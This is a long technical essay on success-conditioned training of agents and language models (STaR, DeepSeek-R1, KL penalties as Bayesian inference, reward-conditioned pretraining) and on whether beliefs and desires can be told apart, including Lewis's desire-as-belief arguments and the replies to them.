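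He also shows that the method is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Taking only one small training step before collecting new episodes is the same as running REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for increasing expected reward. Imitating successes and maximising reward therefore start by changing the policy in the same direction, and they differ in how long the learner keeps training on the same batch of episodes.

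### Repeating the update

Russo left open whether repeated updates reach the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove under fairly mild assumptions that they do, provided the initial policy sometimes takes the necessary actions. Miroslav Štrupl and colleagues had already proved convergence for an equivalent method, and Brun and Sun add bounds on the number of updates. In a one-step choice, each update multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates. The odds on the safe option are 1.5 to 1 after one update and 2.25 to 1 after two, and after ten the agent picks it 98% of the time. The ratio for Russo's two nearly equal options is only 1.02, so reaching 99% would take 230 updates.

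An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because the update only multiplies the existing probability. Brun and Sun analyse exact updates, but with a limited number of episodes, a good but rare action could also drop to zero by chance if none of the sampled successes included it.

### Choosing what counts as success

These guarantees apply to whatever the engineer defines as success. Suppose only a return of at least 4 counts as success in the two-option choice. The agent then always gambles, as it does with a target return of 4. Its success rate doubles, but its average payoff falls. The action-influence is 1, as the identity requires.

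Russo gives a formula for the effect of such a substitute criterion. The gain in true reward from one changed action equals the gain under the faithful criterion multiplied by

√( substitute action-influence / faithful action-influence ) × correlation

where the correlation is between the two criteria's ratings of the actions. Here the square root is √(1 / 0.04) = 5 and the correlation is −1, since the two criteria rank the options in opposite orders. The faithful update gained 0.1, and this one loses 0.5.

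A threshold can also help. If success means a return of at least 3, the correlation is 1 and the square root is 1.67, so the average payoff rises by 0.17, as it did when the user asked for at least 3. In Russo's larger example, 99 options have volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds perform better than the faithful criterion because they single out the reliable option. Very high thresholds favour volatile options that occasionally give nearly 1, and performance drops below that of the original policy. Decision transformers fail in the same way when a user asks for a return that depends on luck.

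### Training on answers that succeeded

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used success conditioning to teach a 6-billion-parameter model to reason. They gave it a few worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

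This loop stops improving when the model can't solve any of the remaining questions, because it then has no new successes to imitate. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had failed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained it on this reasoning as if it had never seen the answer. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training to answer directly. The loop raised this to 68.8% without the supplied answers and 72.5% with them. A model about 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On grade-school mathematics, the score rose by only 4.9 percentage points, from 5.8% to 10.7%.

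DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the method at a much larger scale and alternated it with reinforcement learning. To start training R1, it took reasoning from an earlier model, kept the readable examples with correct answers, and had a third model polish them. After a stage of reinforcement learning, it sampled several answers to each of a large set of questions and kept only the correct, readable ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, which it combined with about 200,000 examples of other kinds for a second round of supervised training.

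Success conditioning probably wasn't the main source of R1's ability. The earlier model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% through reinforcement learning alone. The supervised stages seem mostly to have made such reasoning readable and combined it with other skills. They also show that "success" can include several requirements, here correctness and style.

### Luck in text and in tools

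When the text is the whole environment, adding a token has exactly one result, and if the grade depends only on the finished text, the same answer always gets the same grade. An exact update would therefore raise the success rate to 100% on every question the model sometimes gets right, because the model can reproduce its successful answers in full. The agent in the two-option choice reached only 65% because it could copy the decision to gamble but could not control whether the gamble won.

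Real models fall short of 100% because they learn from samples and have to generalise to new questions. Russo's bound limits the shortfall in a deterministic environment. If the training loss is Δ above its minimum, the success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the exact policy's. For a guaranteed gap of at most 10 percentage points, Δ must be at most 0.02 for a whole answer. Answers in DeepSeek's supervised data average 5,355 tokens, and at that length the guarantee requires an extremely close fit, with an average excess loss below four millionths per token.

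The model can still be right by accident. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a random guess on a five-way question is correct about 20% of the time, however poor the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts contain sound reasoning and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half contain nonsense followed by a guess. Keeping only the correct answers reduces the share of nonsense from 50% to 18%, or to 36% if the questions are yes-or-no. When Zelikman and colleagues made sampling more random to get more examples, the model produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the steps it wrote out in arithmetic became meaningless. The filter did have some effect on quality, since crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's reasoning above the original's on questions that both answered correctly.

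Errors in grading can also make the outcome of an episode partly random again, as it was for the coin. This happens, for example, if human raters sometimes approve a bad answer.

Luck can distort success conditioning more when a language model uses tools than when it only writes text. A calculator or a program in a fixed sandbox always gives the same result for the same input, so it adds no luck. A web search, a failing server or a human user can respond differently each time, in ways the model doesn't control. Russo's guarantee that an exact update doesn't reduce the success rate still holds, provided the criterion of success is faithful, but successful episodes overrepresent good luck. Suppose a website loads half the time, and an agent succeeds in 95% of the episodes where it loads and 5% of those where it doesn't. Only one successful episode in 20 will show the agent coping with a failed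 page, although half of all episodes include one. Russo's error bound includes a penalty for this mismatch, which disappears when the environment is deterministic.

Training the model to predict the tools' responses as well as its own actions can make this worse, because the model would then learn to overestimate the chance of favorable responses. Russo's version of the training loss covers only the agent's actions, which avoids this error.

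### The pretrained model as a prior

Much reinforcement learning on language models adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model π₀. If x is a complete text and r(x) its reward, training maximises

E[ r(x) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty is more than a safeguard. The policy that maximises this objective is

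π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp( r(x) / β )

Training a language model on a reward can be treated as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood, as in control as inference. Levine had to prevent the posterior from changing the dynamics of the environment, but a text on its own has no such dynamics. Training moves the model towards the posterior by variational inference, and discarding unacceptable samples also gives a posterior.

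Success conditioning is the limit of the posterior as β approaches zero. Suppose that a pretrained model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers sampled from the posterior are correct 40% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 0.2. In the limit, the posterior is the pretrained model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct.

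Without any penalty, a model can maximise the objective by always producing the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be a bad language model even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, since people want varied answers. They report that related methods which minimise a divergence without maximising reward work well, and conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation. They concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities in training or give much help in choosing settings such as β.

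Evidence since then has been mixed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 steps with a very small penalty coefficient, 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the prior was renewed about 26 times. If training had reached the posterior each time, the same reward would have counted as evidence 26 times, whereas a Bayesian counts a piece of evidence once. The model reasoned much better, but it also mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so the weak penalty may have caused the kind of problem that Korbak and colleagues feared.

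The Bayesian reading extends to agents, but it needs some care. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for whole trajectories, and its proof compares all possible distributions over them. If tools respond at random, the agent can't produce some of those distributions because it doesn't control the tools' responses. The exact posterior would then be optimistic in the same way as Levine's uncorrected version.

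### Telling the model what is good

Engineers can also keep the bad text and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a reward model scores the training text, special tokens mark passages as good or bad based on those scores, and the language model learns to predict each token given the markers. To get good text, a user starts the prompt with the "good" marker. Of the five pretraining objectives compared on three tasks, this one gave the best trade-off between satisfying human preferences and keeping the model's abilities. It also satisfied preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, which the researchers describe as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also covers this method.

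Ximing Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea to fine-tuning in 2022 with a method called Quark. It sorts a model's answers into bands by reward, gives each band a token, and trains the model to produce answers from a band when given that band's token. It then samples new answers using the token for the highest band and repeats the process.

In *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the tokens with plain sentences, such as a request for a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85. They also changed the goal from scoring within a band to exceeding a threshold. Each answer can therefore serve as an example for every threshold its score exceeds, though they kept only thresholds above the median score. Training uses a fixed set of scored answers, with no new sampling.

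They tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters, running each experiment three times. The table gives results on programming problems. The efficiency score compares a program's speed with that of reference solutions and is zero for programs that fail the tests.

| Training method | Programs that pass the tests | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best 25% of answers | 72.3% | 0.563 |
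| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 67.5% | 0.498 |
| A token for each reward band | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Thresholds stated in plain sentences | 77.7% | 0.714 |

The method also outperformed the other offline methods at avoiding toxic text and recommending products. Quark and conventional reinforcement learning, which generate new answers during training, did better still. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the highest threshold covers the same answers as the top band. Any gain must therefore come from how the model generalises across thresholds, and perhaps from what it already knew about phrases like "greater than". Their results suggest that it does generalise, but they come from one small model and a fixed set of scored answers, so they don't show how far a model can exceed its training data when a user asks for a higher score.

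### The four questions

During training, the goal is specified outside the model by a grader, a filter or a reward function. Afterwards it exists only as changes to the same weights that encode the model's knowledge of language and the world. The model doesn't score its options against a stored criterion. In a reward-conditioned model, part of the goal is still given in the prompt, as a "good" marker or a threshold, but the weights determine how the model responds to it.

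The grader applies the same standard throughout training, so evidence about the world doesn't revise the criterion. In the Bayesian reading, the reward takes the place of evidence, although it isn't an observation about the world. After training, new information in a prompt can change the model's answers but not its weights. Further training on ordinary text could weaken the effect of the goal, whether or not the text had any bearing on what is good.

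Changing the goal of a model trained only on successful samples requires training again with a different grader, preferably from the original model. If the training used a marker or a written threshold, the user can change the goal by editing the prompt, within the range that the training covered. An engineer who has kept both the original model π₀ and the new model π₊ can recover part of the criterion, because the ratio π₊ / π₀ for an action equals Q / V, the action's success rate relative to the original model's average. The new model alone isn't enough. If it picks the safe option 60% of the time, it may have started at 50% and learned that the safe option succeeds more often, or started at 60% and learned that both options succeed equally often.

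Whether the goal distorts a model's predictions depends on how success is judged. A pretrained model estimates what text comes next, and training it never to curse makes it a worse predictor of people who do. Its statements about the world can also become less accurate. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell a user that a fair gamble will win or lose, and raters approve 80% of the win predictions and 40% of the loss predictions. After one update, the model predicts a win 67% of the time. If the grader instead rewards only correct answers, the update should make the model's answers more accurate.

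## Same choices from different beliefs and desires

An agent's choices alone may not reveal which beliefs and goals produced them, and expected utility theory shows why. It scores an option by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility (a number for how much the agent values it) and adding up the products. Different factors can give the same product, so one can move part of a utility into a probability without changing any choice. If that makes the line between belief and desire arbitrary, then whether a system's goal belongs to its beliefs or its desires is only a question of notation.

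### Trading probability for utility

Rosas and colleagues call this freedom "object duality". In its simplest form, probabilities and utilities swap places. The payoffs in the two-option choice, 3, 4 and 0, add up to 7, so dividing by 7 turns them into a probability distribution: 3/7, 4/7 and 0. The old probabilities, multiplied by 7, become the utilities. The safe option then gives a utility of 7 to the payoff of 3, which has probability 3/7, so it still scores 3. The gamble gives a utility of 3.5 to each of the payoffs of 4 and 0, which have probabilities 4/7 and 0, so it still scores 2. But this is an unnatural description of a gambler, because the agent expects the same payoffs whatever it does and its choice of option determines what it wants.

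A transformation that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker worked out in the 1960s gives a more natural result. It multiplies each probability by a positive number g(u) that depends on the utility, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divides each utility by the same g(u):

p′ = g(u) p / Σ g(u) p

u′ = u / g(u)

In each product of p′ and u′, the two factors of g(u) cancel. If g is a constant plus a multiple of u, g(u) = α + βu, an option whose expected utility was x now scores

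x / (α + βx)

This increases with x whenever α is positive, so the ranking of the options does not change. The table shows the transformation applied to the two-option choice with g(u) = 1 + u.

| | Realist | Hopeful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning the gamble | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Utility of 4 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Utility of 3 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Utility of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the gamble | 2 | 2/3 |
| Score of the safe option | 3 | 3/4 |

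The hopeful agent thinks it would probably win, but it hardly prefers a 4 to a 3, so it takes the safe option, as the realist does. The two also agree at any other odds. The realist gambles when it believes the chance of winning exceeds 3/4, and the hopeful agent gambles when it believes the chance exceeds 15/16, which is the value the transformation gives for 3/4. With g(u) = 1 − 0.2u, the transformation instead produces a pessimistic agent with strong desires. It gives a win a probability of 1/6, values a 4 at 20 and a 3 at 7.5, and also takes the safe option.

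If the agent's beliefs change, its utilities must also change for its choices to stay the same. An agent that believed it had a 5/6 chance of winning but kept the realist's utilities would value the gamble at 3.33 and take it. Conditioning on success led to a similar mistake, because it raised the chance of winning to 98% without lowering the prize's utility.

### Two coordinates of one thing

Abram Demski, one of the sources Rosas and colleagues cite for the transformation, published a geometric version in 2018 and credited the idea to Scott Garrabrant. He gives every event two coordinates, its probability and its probability multiplied by its value. If two events can't both happen, the coordinates of "one event or the other" are the sums of their coordinates. An event's value is its second coordinate divided by its first, which is the slope of the line from the origin to its point.

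Suppose the agent in the two-option choice thinks it equally likely to pick either option. The safe option then has coordinates (0.5, 1.5) and a slope of 3, and gambling has coordinates (0.5, 1) and a slope of 2. The transformation with g(u) = 1 + u adds the second coordinate to the first. This moves the points to (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), with slopes of 3/4 and 2/3, so the safe option is still steeper. The first coordinates now add up to 3.5, and dividing everything by 3.5 makes them probabilities again. On Demski's view, the agent's preferences fix how the points lie relative to each other, but we partly choose which direction to call "probability". He takes this to suggest that probability and utility have no meaning in isolation, and that a probability may be closer to a measure of how much the agent cares about a possible world.

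This freedom is limited because no event can have a negative probability. If an agent's utilities are unbounded both above and below, any non-constant g is negative somewhere, so only one probability distribution fits the agent's preferences.

The transformed beliefs can also be strange. The hopeful agent treats its own decision to gamble as evidence about the coin. It gives the coin a 5/6 chance of landing well if it gambles, but a 1/2 chance if it takes the safe option, because the safe payoff doesn't depend on the coin. In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. Turning the axes by 30 degrees leaves her preference for the left path intact, but she now believes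 that if she goes left, the world with the swamp is 75% likely. Demski finds this odd but accepts it as a consequence of the theory.

### Utility as description length

Another identity turns utilities directly into probabilities. Give each outcome the probability

q = exp(u) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(u)

Then u = log q + log Z. Since log Z is the same for every option, an agent that maximises expected utility also maximises the expected value of log q. In information theory, an efficient code gives probable outcomes short descriptions and improbable outcomes long ones, as Morse code uses a single dot for "e". The ideal length in a code designed for q is −log q, so the agent acts to minimise the expected length of the outcome's description.

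In the two-option choice, q is the same as the active inference agent's preference distribution. The ideal description is 0.47 bits long for a payoff of 4, 1.91 bits for 3 and 6.24 bits for 0. The safe option always needs 1.91 bits and the gamble needs 3.36 bits on average, so the agent chooses the safe option.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, illustrates the idea with building a house. Under a model that assigns high probability to there being a house, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the world. He stresses that this model is deliberately "wrong". The builder uses it as a target without believing it, and uses another model to predict the effects of the building work. The target isn't unique, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number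 changes the target model but not the choices.

The average description length divides into two parts:

E[ −log q ] = H(p) + KL( p ‖ q )

Here p is the distribution of outcomes that the agent predicts. Active inference counts only the KL divergence as risk, so the gamble's unpredictability lowered its risk. Wentworth suggests making the two objectives agree by including every source of randomness in the description, whether or not the agent's choice involves it. If someone tosses the coin and the agent sees it land even when it takes the safe option, the entropy is the same for both options. The risks become 1.33 for the safe option and 2.33 for the gamble, a gap of exactly 1, which matches the gap in average payoff. At a precision of 1, the agent would then take the safe option 73% of the time instead of 58%.

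Writers on active inference use the identity in both directions. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, recover a utility by taking the logarithm of the preference distribution. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* converts the payoffs of a game into prior beliefs about outcomes, which it describes as "not motivationally neutral". Changing the payoffs would change these priors even if the agent had learned nothing about what was likely to happen.

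Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, argue that value is evidence for the agent's model of the world. They call the usual account circular, because in it optimal behaviour maximises value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They replace the reward function with prior beliefs about the states the agent will occupy, and argue that learning or natural selection can explain where these priors come from. But learning or natural selection could equally explain where a reward function comes from, so this advantage doesn't depend on calling the goal a belief.

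They also claim that priors can describe more behaviour than value functions can. A value function over states works like a landscape that the agent climbs, so it can't specify movements that loop, such as walking and writing. The claim holds for values attached to states alone, but a reward for moving from one state to another could also produce a loop, so the result seems to depend on what the values are attached to.

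### The complete class theorem

Friston and colleagues connect the exchange of costs for priors with the complete class theorem, a result in statistical decision theory. The forum essay *Complete Class* explains the theorem for finite problems. It assumes a set of possible worlds and a loss function, which gives the cost of each action in each world. A rule for choosing actions is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The theorem says that a rule is admissible exactly when some prior over the worlds makes it the best choice on average. (A technical exception concerns priors that give some world a probability of zero.)

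Suppose there are two possible worlds. Action A is worth 2 in both, B is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither B nor C beats A in both worlds, but choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected value of 5.5 in each, so A isn't admissible, and no prior would make it the best choice. In the two-option choice, the worlds are the two ways the gamble's coin can land. Each option does better in one of them, so both are admissible. The safe option is best if the prior probability of a win is at most 3/4, and the gamble is best if it is at least 3/4.

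*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* cites the theorem in arguing that an agent's costs can be treated as priors. Friston and colleagues note that different pairs of prior and cost function can produce the same decisions, and say that replacing costs with priors resolves this ambiguity in one sense. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* applies the theorem to a class of neural networks and concludes that any of them that minimises its cost function behaves as if it were doing Bayesian inference under some model of the world.

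The theorem gives no reason to drop the losses and keep the prior, because it takes the losses as given and proves that a prior exists, so the agents it describes have both. The non-uniqueness that Friston and colleagues mention is no reason either, since one could equally hold the prior fixed and adjust the losses.

The theorem also doesn't show that the "prior" is a belief. *Complete Class* points out that the same proof works if the possible worlds are replaced by people, each with their own preferences over a group's actions. The numbers in the proof are then the weights that the group gives to its members, which nobody would call beliefs. To say that a network has a prior in the ordinary sense, we need reason to think that the numbers change in response to evidence about the world. The fact that the network is optimal for those numbers doesn't give us one.

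### What the exchange leaves in place

Rosas and colleagues describe their framework as neutral between active inference and standard reinforcement learning, and they don't conclude that belief and desire are the same. The argument here against equating the two is original except where a source is cited.

Every version of the exchange starts with a probability function and a utility function and ends with one of each. One can try to move all of the utility into the probabilities by shrinking the constant in g. With g(u) = 0.01 + u, the agent gives a win a probability of 99.75% and assigns utilities of 0.9975 to a payoff of 4 and 0.9967 to a payoff of 3. Its preference for the safe option now depends on tiny differences in utility. With g(u) = u, every positive payoff has a utility of 1, so the two options tie.

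The description-length identity also uses separate functions for beliefs and goals. Wentworth needs a target as well as a world model, and Sweeney and colleagues put the agent's goals in a separate distribution from its model of the environment. Probability and value can be distinguished even in Jeffrey's theory, which assigns both to the same propositions. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that the value of a broad proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, so it changes with the odds. Beliefs can be factored out by looking at propositions that leave nothing open. If losing is worth 0, gambling is worth 2 at even odds and 3 when the chance of winning is three in four, but gambling and winning is worth 4 in both cases.

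Choices alone may still not determine an agent's probability function or its utility function. Leonard Savage's theory, the standard account of how choices reveal beliefs, does give each agent a single probability distribution. But according to *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, Savage treats states, which have probabilities, and consequences, which have utilities, as distinct kinds. His theory also excludes the hopeful agent, because it doesn't let the probability of a state depend on what the agent does.

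However, Savage's probabilities are unique only on the assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Without it, an agent could believe that the coin lands well 5/6 of the time, and value payoffs at 3/5 of their face value when it does and three times face value when it doesn't. The gamble is then worth 5/6 × 2.4 = 2, and the safe option 5/6 × 1.8 + 1/6 × 9 = 3, exactly as for the realist. The assumption is plausible for coins, because few people care how a coin lands apart from the payoff. It is less plausible for the woman with the infection, who may have little use for money if she stays ill. If she turns down a bet that pays out if she stays ill, she may expect to recover, or she may not value the winnings.

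This shows that choices alone can't identify an agent's beliefs and desires, but other evidence might. Similarly, you can't work out a rectangle's length from its area alone, but you can measure the length with a ruler.

If we can read an artificial agent's internal quantities, we can test whether its beliefs depend on its desires by varying the prize and checking its forecast for the coin. The realist's forecast is 1/2 whatever the prize. For the same coin, the hopeful agent's forecast is 5/6 when the prize is 4, 3/4 when it is 2 and 1/2 when it is 0. Changing the prize alters only the realist's utility function, but both the utility function and the forecast of the hopeful agent. An agent with a separate preference distribution counts as a realist on this test, because replacing its preferences leaves its forecast at 1/2.

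Updating provides further evidence about an agent's beliefs and desires, but only if one can see which quantities change. If the realist and the hopeful agent both learn by Bayes' rule, they go on making the same choices after every observation. But if the agent comes to care less about the prize while learning nothing about the coin, the realist's description of the change is simpler, because only a utility changes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey and Bolker's framework to cover refinements of values as well as of factual beliefs, and proves a theorem about the benefit of refining values. The difference between learning a fact and revising a value is therefore useful even in a framework where different beliefs and desires can represent the same preferences.

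The equivalence matters most for systems whose internal quantities don't divide into beliefs and desires. Demski suggests that it is often practical to think of an agent as having an expected value for every event and no utility function from which those values derive. A network that stores only the value of each action comes close to this. If it assigns 2 to the gamble and 3 to the safe option, the 2 could reflect a fair coin and a prize of 4, or a coin that wins one time in four and a prize of 8. There might be traces of the odds elsewhere in the network, but if there are none, any division of its values into beliefs and desires comes from the theorist.

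## Lewis's proof against identifying desire with belief

The exchanges of probability for utility always leave an agent with one function of each kind. Some anti-Humeans make a stronger claim, that a rational agent's desires follow from its beliefs about what is good. If they are right, the agent's probabilities determine its utilities. The philosopher David Lewis put this view in decision-theoretic terms and argued against it in two papers, *Desire as belief* (1988) and *Desire as belief II* (1996). He argued that, except in trivial cases, an agent who learns from evidence can't keep its desires and beliefs matched in this way.

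### The thesis

Let P(A) be an agent's credence in a proposition A, meaning its degree of belief, and let V(A) be the degree to which it desires A. Lewis writes A° (pronounced "A halo") for the proposition that A would be good. The thesis is

V(A) = P(A°)

Someone who is 90% confident that a new bridge would be good desires the bridge to degree 0.9. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so desires must be measured on that scale too. Lewis leaves open what goodness is and, for simplicity, ignores degrees of goodness.

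In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) spell out what the thesis requires. For each A there is one proposition A°, which stays the same whatever the agent believes, and the equation holds for all credences a rational agent could have. It must therefore keep holding as the agent learns.

V also has to obey the usual rule of expected value, in which the value of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true:

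V(A) = Σ V(A and Eᵢ) × P(Eᵢ | A)

Here the Eᵢ are alternatives of which exactly one is true. In the two-option choice, the gamble's value of 2 is such an average.

### The proof

The short proof, from Lewis's 1996 paper, begins with *invariance*, the claim that learning A doesn't change V(A). Gambling is worth 2 to someone both when she doubts that she will gamble and after she has placed the bet, because the average is taken on the supposition that she gambles. Its value changes only when she sees the coin.

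Now suppose that the agent learns A. If the thesis still holds, V(A) equals her new credence in A°, which is P(A° | A). By invariance V(A) is what it was before, namely P(A°), so

P(A° | A) = P(A°)

The proposition that A would be good must be probabilistically independent of A. The thesis has to hold after any further learning, so this independence must too.

It doesn't. Suppose the woman with the infection joins a trial in which a coin toss decides who receives an antibiotic. Let A be the proposition that she received it, and A° the proposition that receiving it would be good, which is true if her infection is bacterial. She gives each a probability of 1/2, and the coin toss makes them independent. A doctor who knows whether each is true then tells her that at least one is.

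| | Before the remark | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Received it, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Received it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did not receive it, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did not receive it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability of A° | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability of A° given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After the remark, the thesis requires her to desire the drug to degree 2/3. If she then learns that she received it, the thesis requires a degree of 1/2, although by invariance her desire should not change. Other evidence produces the same conflict. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) uses the news that A and A° are not both true, after which A° has probability 1/3, but probability 0 given A.

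The 1988 proof is more complicated and covers evidence that changes probabilities without making anything certain. If the woman isn't sure that she heard the doctor correctly, the remark might raise her credence that at least one is true only from 0.75 to 0.9. P(A°) then rises to 0.6, but V(A) is still 0.5 if receiving the drug is worth 1 when it is good and 0 when it isn't. Hájek and Pettit add that weakening the thesis to near-equality or proportionality doesn't help, because the gap between the two sides can be large and either side can be the larger.

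The trivial exceptions are narrow. If A and A° are independent and the agent is uncertain of both, evidence like the doctor's remark will break the independence. So an agent who is uncertain whether A is true would have to be certain whether A is good, and V(A) would be 0 or 1. If the agent has not ruled out three or more possibilities, the averaging rule then makes them all equally desirable, because the value of "one or the other" of any two must also be 0 or 1. An agent who thinks that payoffs of 3, 4 and 0 are all possible would have to want them equally. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) argues for this kind of result.

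### Good if it happens

Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied with a small change to the formula:

V(A) = P(A° | A)

The change is sensible because the woman cares whether the drug is good in the cases where she receives it. Her desire for it is 1/2 before the doctor's remark, after it, and when she learns that she received it. Conditioning on A a second time changes nothing, so this version always satisfies invariance.

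Lewis answered that Price's formula is a different view in disguise. Take a possibility w so specific that it settles everything, including what is good. P(w° | w) must then be 1 or 0, so w has a value of 1 or 0. Let "Good" be the proposition that one of the possibilities worth 1 is the actual one. The averaging rule now gives

V(A) = P(Good | A)

Lewis called this view Desire by Necessity. If Good is the same for everyone, all rational agents have the same ultimate aim and differ only in their opinions about how to achieve it. Lewis described it as "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". According to *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017), Lewis did not try to refute this view, only the more moderate claim that beliefs fix an agent's desires even though equally rational and well-informed agents may want different things.

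Later work has not settled whether Desire by Necessity is true. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept a version of it, on which a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. This version allows for degrees of goodness. If options with goodness 3 and goodness 4 are both definitely good, the original thesis values them equally, but expected goodness can rank the second higher. However, *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* proves that the thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

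Campbell himself argues that Lewis's proof is unsound. It would trivially be good for Good to be true, so the thesis gives Good a value of 1 and its negation a value of 0. From this and the averaging rule he derives

P(A°) = P(Good | A)

A° is then implicitly a conditional, and it is always independent of A. On his view, Lewis begged the question by treating A and A° as ordinary propositions that could overlap in any proportion.

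Campbell recognises a problem with this rescue. If the equation holds for all credences, the agent must give A° a probability of 1 after learning that Good is true, and 0 after learning that Good is false. A° therefore always has the same probability as Good, so P(Good | A) = P(Good). Whether the woman received the drug would have no bearing on whether things went well. The argument adapts a proof about conditionals that Lewis published in 1976. Campbell replies that it differs from the argument he criticises, and that the 1976 results are controversial. But one way to resist those results is to deny that conditionals are ordinary propositions, and the thesis needs A° to be one. So the thesis fails either way, though not quite for the reason Lewis gave.

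### Goodness that depends on the agent

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but revise the thesis that desires are beliefs. Lewis assumed that A° stays fixed while the agent's credences change. If "good" is indexical, like "here" or "mine", then "A is good" can express a different proposition when the agent's state of mind changes, and the proof no longer applies. G. E. Moore described one such theory, on which calling something good expresses the belief that one approves of it.

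In the drug trial, the new A° would need a probability of 1/2 after the doctor's remark, but no proposition in the table has that probability, since three possibilities at 1/3 each can only add up to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Hájek and Pettit mention this difficulty and suggest restricting the thesis to agents whose credences take every value between 0 and 1, so that some proposition always has the right probability.

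Lewis foresaw this option and dismissed it as too easy, since nothing makes the matching proposition the proposition that A is *good*. Hájek and Pettit respond that several established ethical theories give a reason to think it is. Many consequentialists, for instance, hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results, given the agent's own credences. On this view "right", like "rational", changes its reference when those credences change.

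Their examples differ in how much they help an anti-Humean. If believing that something is good is believing that one approves of it, the belief is about a pro-attitude one already has, and a Humean can agree that the two go together. Hájek and Pettit concede something like this when they suggest that Hume wanted to separate desires from beliefs about the desire-independent world. The consequentialist version still needs an account of goodness, which again raises the question of whether beliefs about goodness fix our desires.

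### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List keep A° fixed and limit what the agent can learn. They treat each possible world as a pair made up of a complete set of non-evaluative facts and a complete set of evaluative facts, such as what is good. If the agent's probability for a world is always the product of its probabilities for the two parts, no non-evaluative fact is evidence about what is good. The thesis and invariance then both hold, as long as A is purely non-evaluative, A° is purely evaluative and the agent learns only non-evaluative facts. This excludes the doctor's remark, which mixes the two kinds of fact.

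The construction is consistent, which is all that they claim for it, but its evaluative beliefs look a lot like desires. No discovery about the world can revise them, which is one of the marks by which Junker and colleagues identify a desire. Unlike desires, though, they might still change in response to moral argument. In the trial, "receiving the drug would be good" depends on what caused the infection, so it isn't purely evaluative. Bradley and List accordingly regard the thesis as least objectionable when A specifies every non-evaluative fact.

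They add that invariance itself becomes doubtful when facts and values are correlated. Someone who is bad at sprinting but good at the high jump would prefer a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers. If he learned that he would sprint well, he might prefer one that favours sprinters. The example seems weaker than they suggest, because invariance concerns how learning A affects the value of A. Learning that he would sprint well changes the value of something else, a standard of athleticism, and the averaging rule already predicts that change.

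### Changing the decision theory

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) attack invariance more directly in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, arguing that it contradicts the standard formulation of the decision theory Lewis used. The contradiction is easy to see under a common convention in Richard Jeffrey's version, which sets the value of anything certain to 0. A proposition's value then measures how welcome the news of it would be. For an agent equally likely to pick either option, gambling is worth −0.5 beforehand and 0 once the agent knows that it gambled, because old news is neither good nor bad. Stefánsson also questions invariance in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, although Jeffrey himself assumed it.

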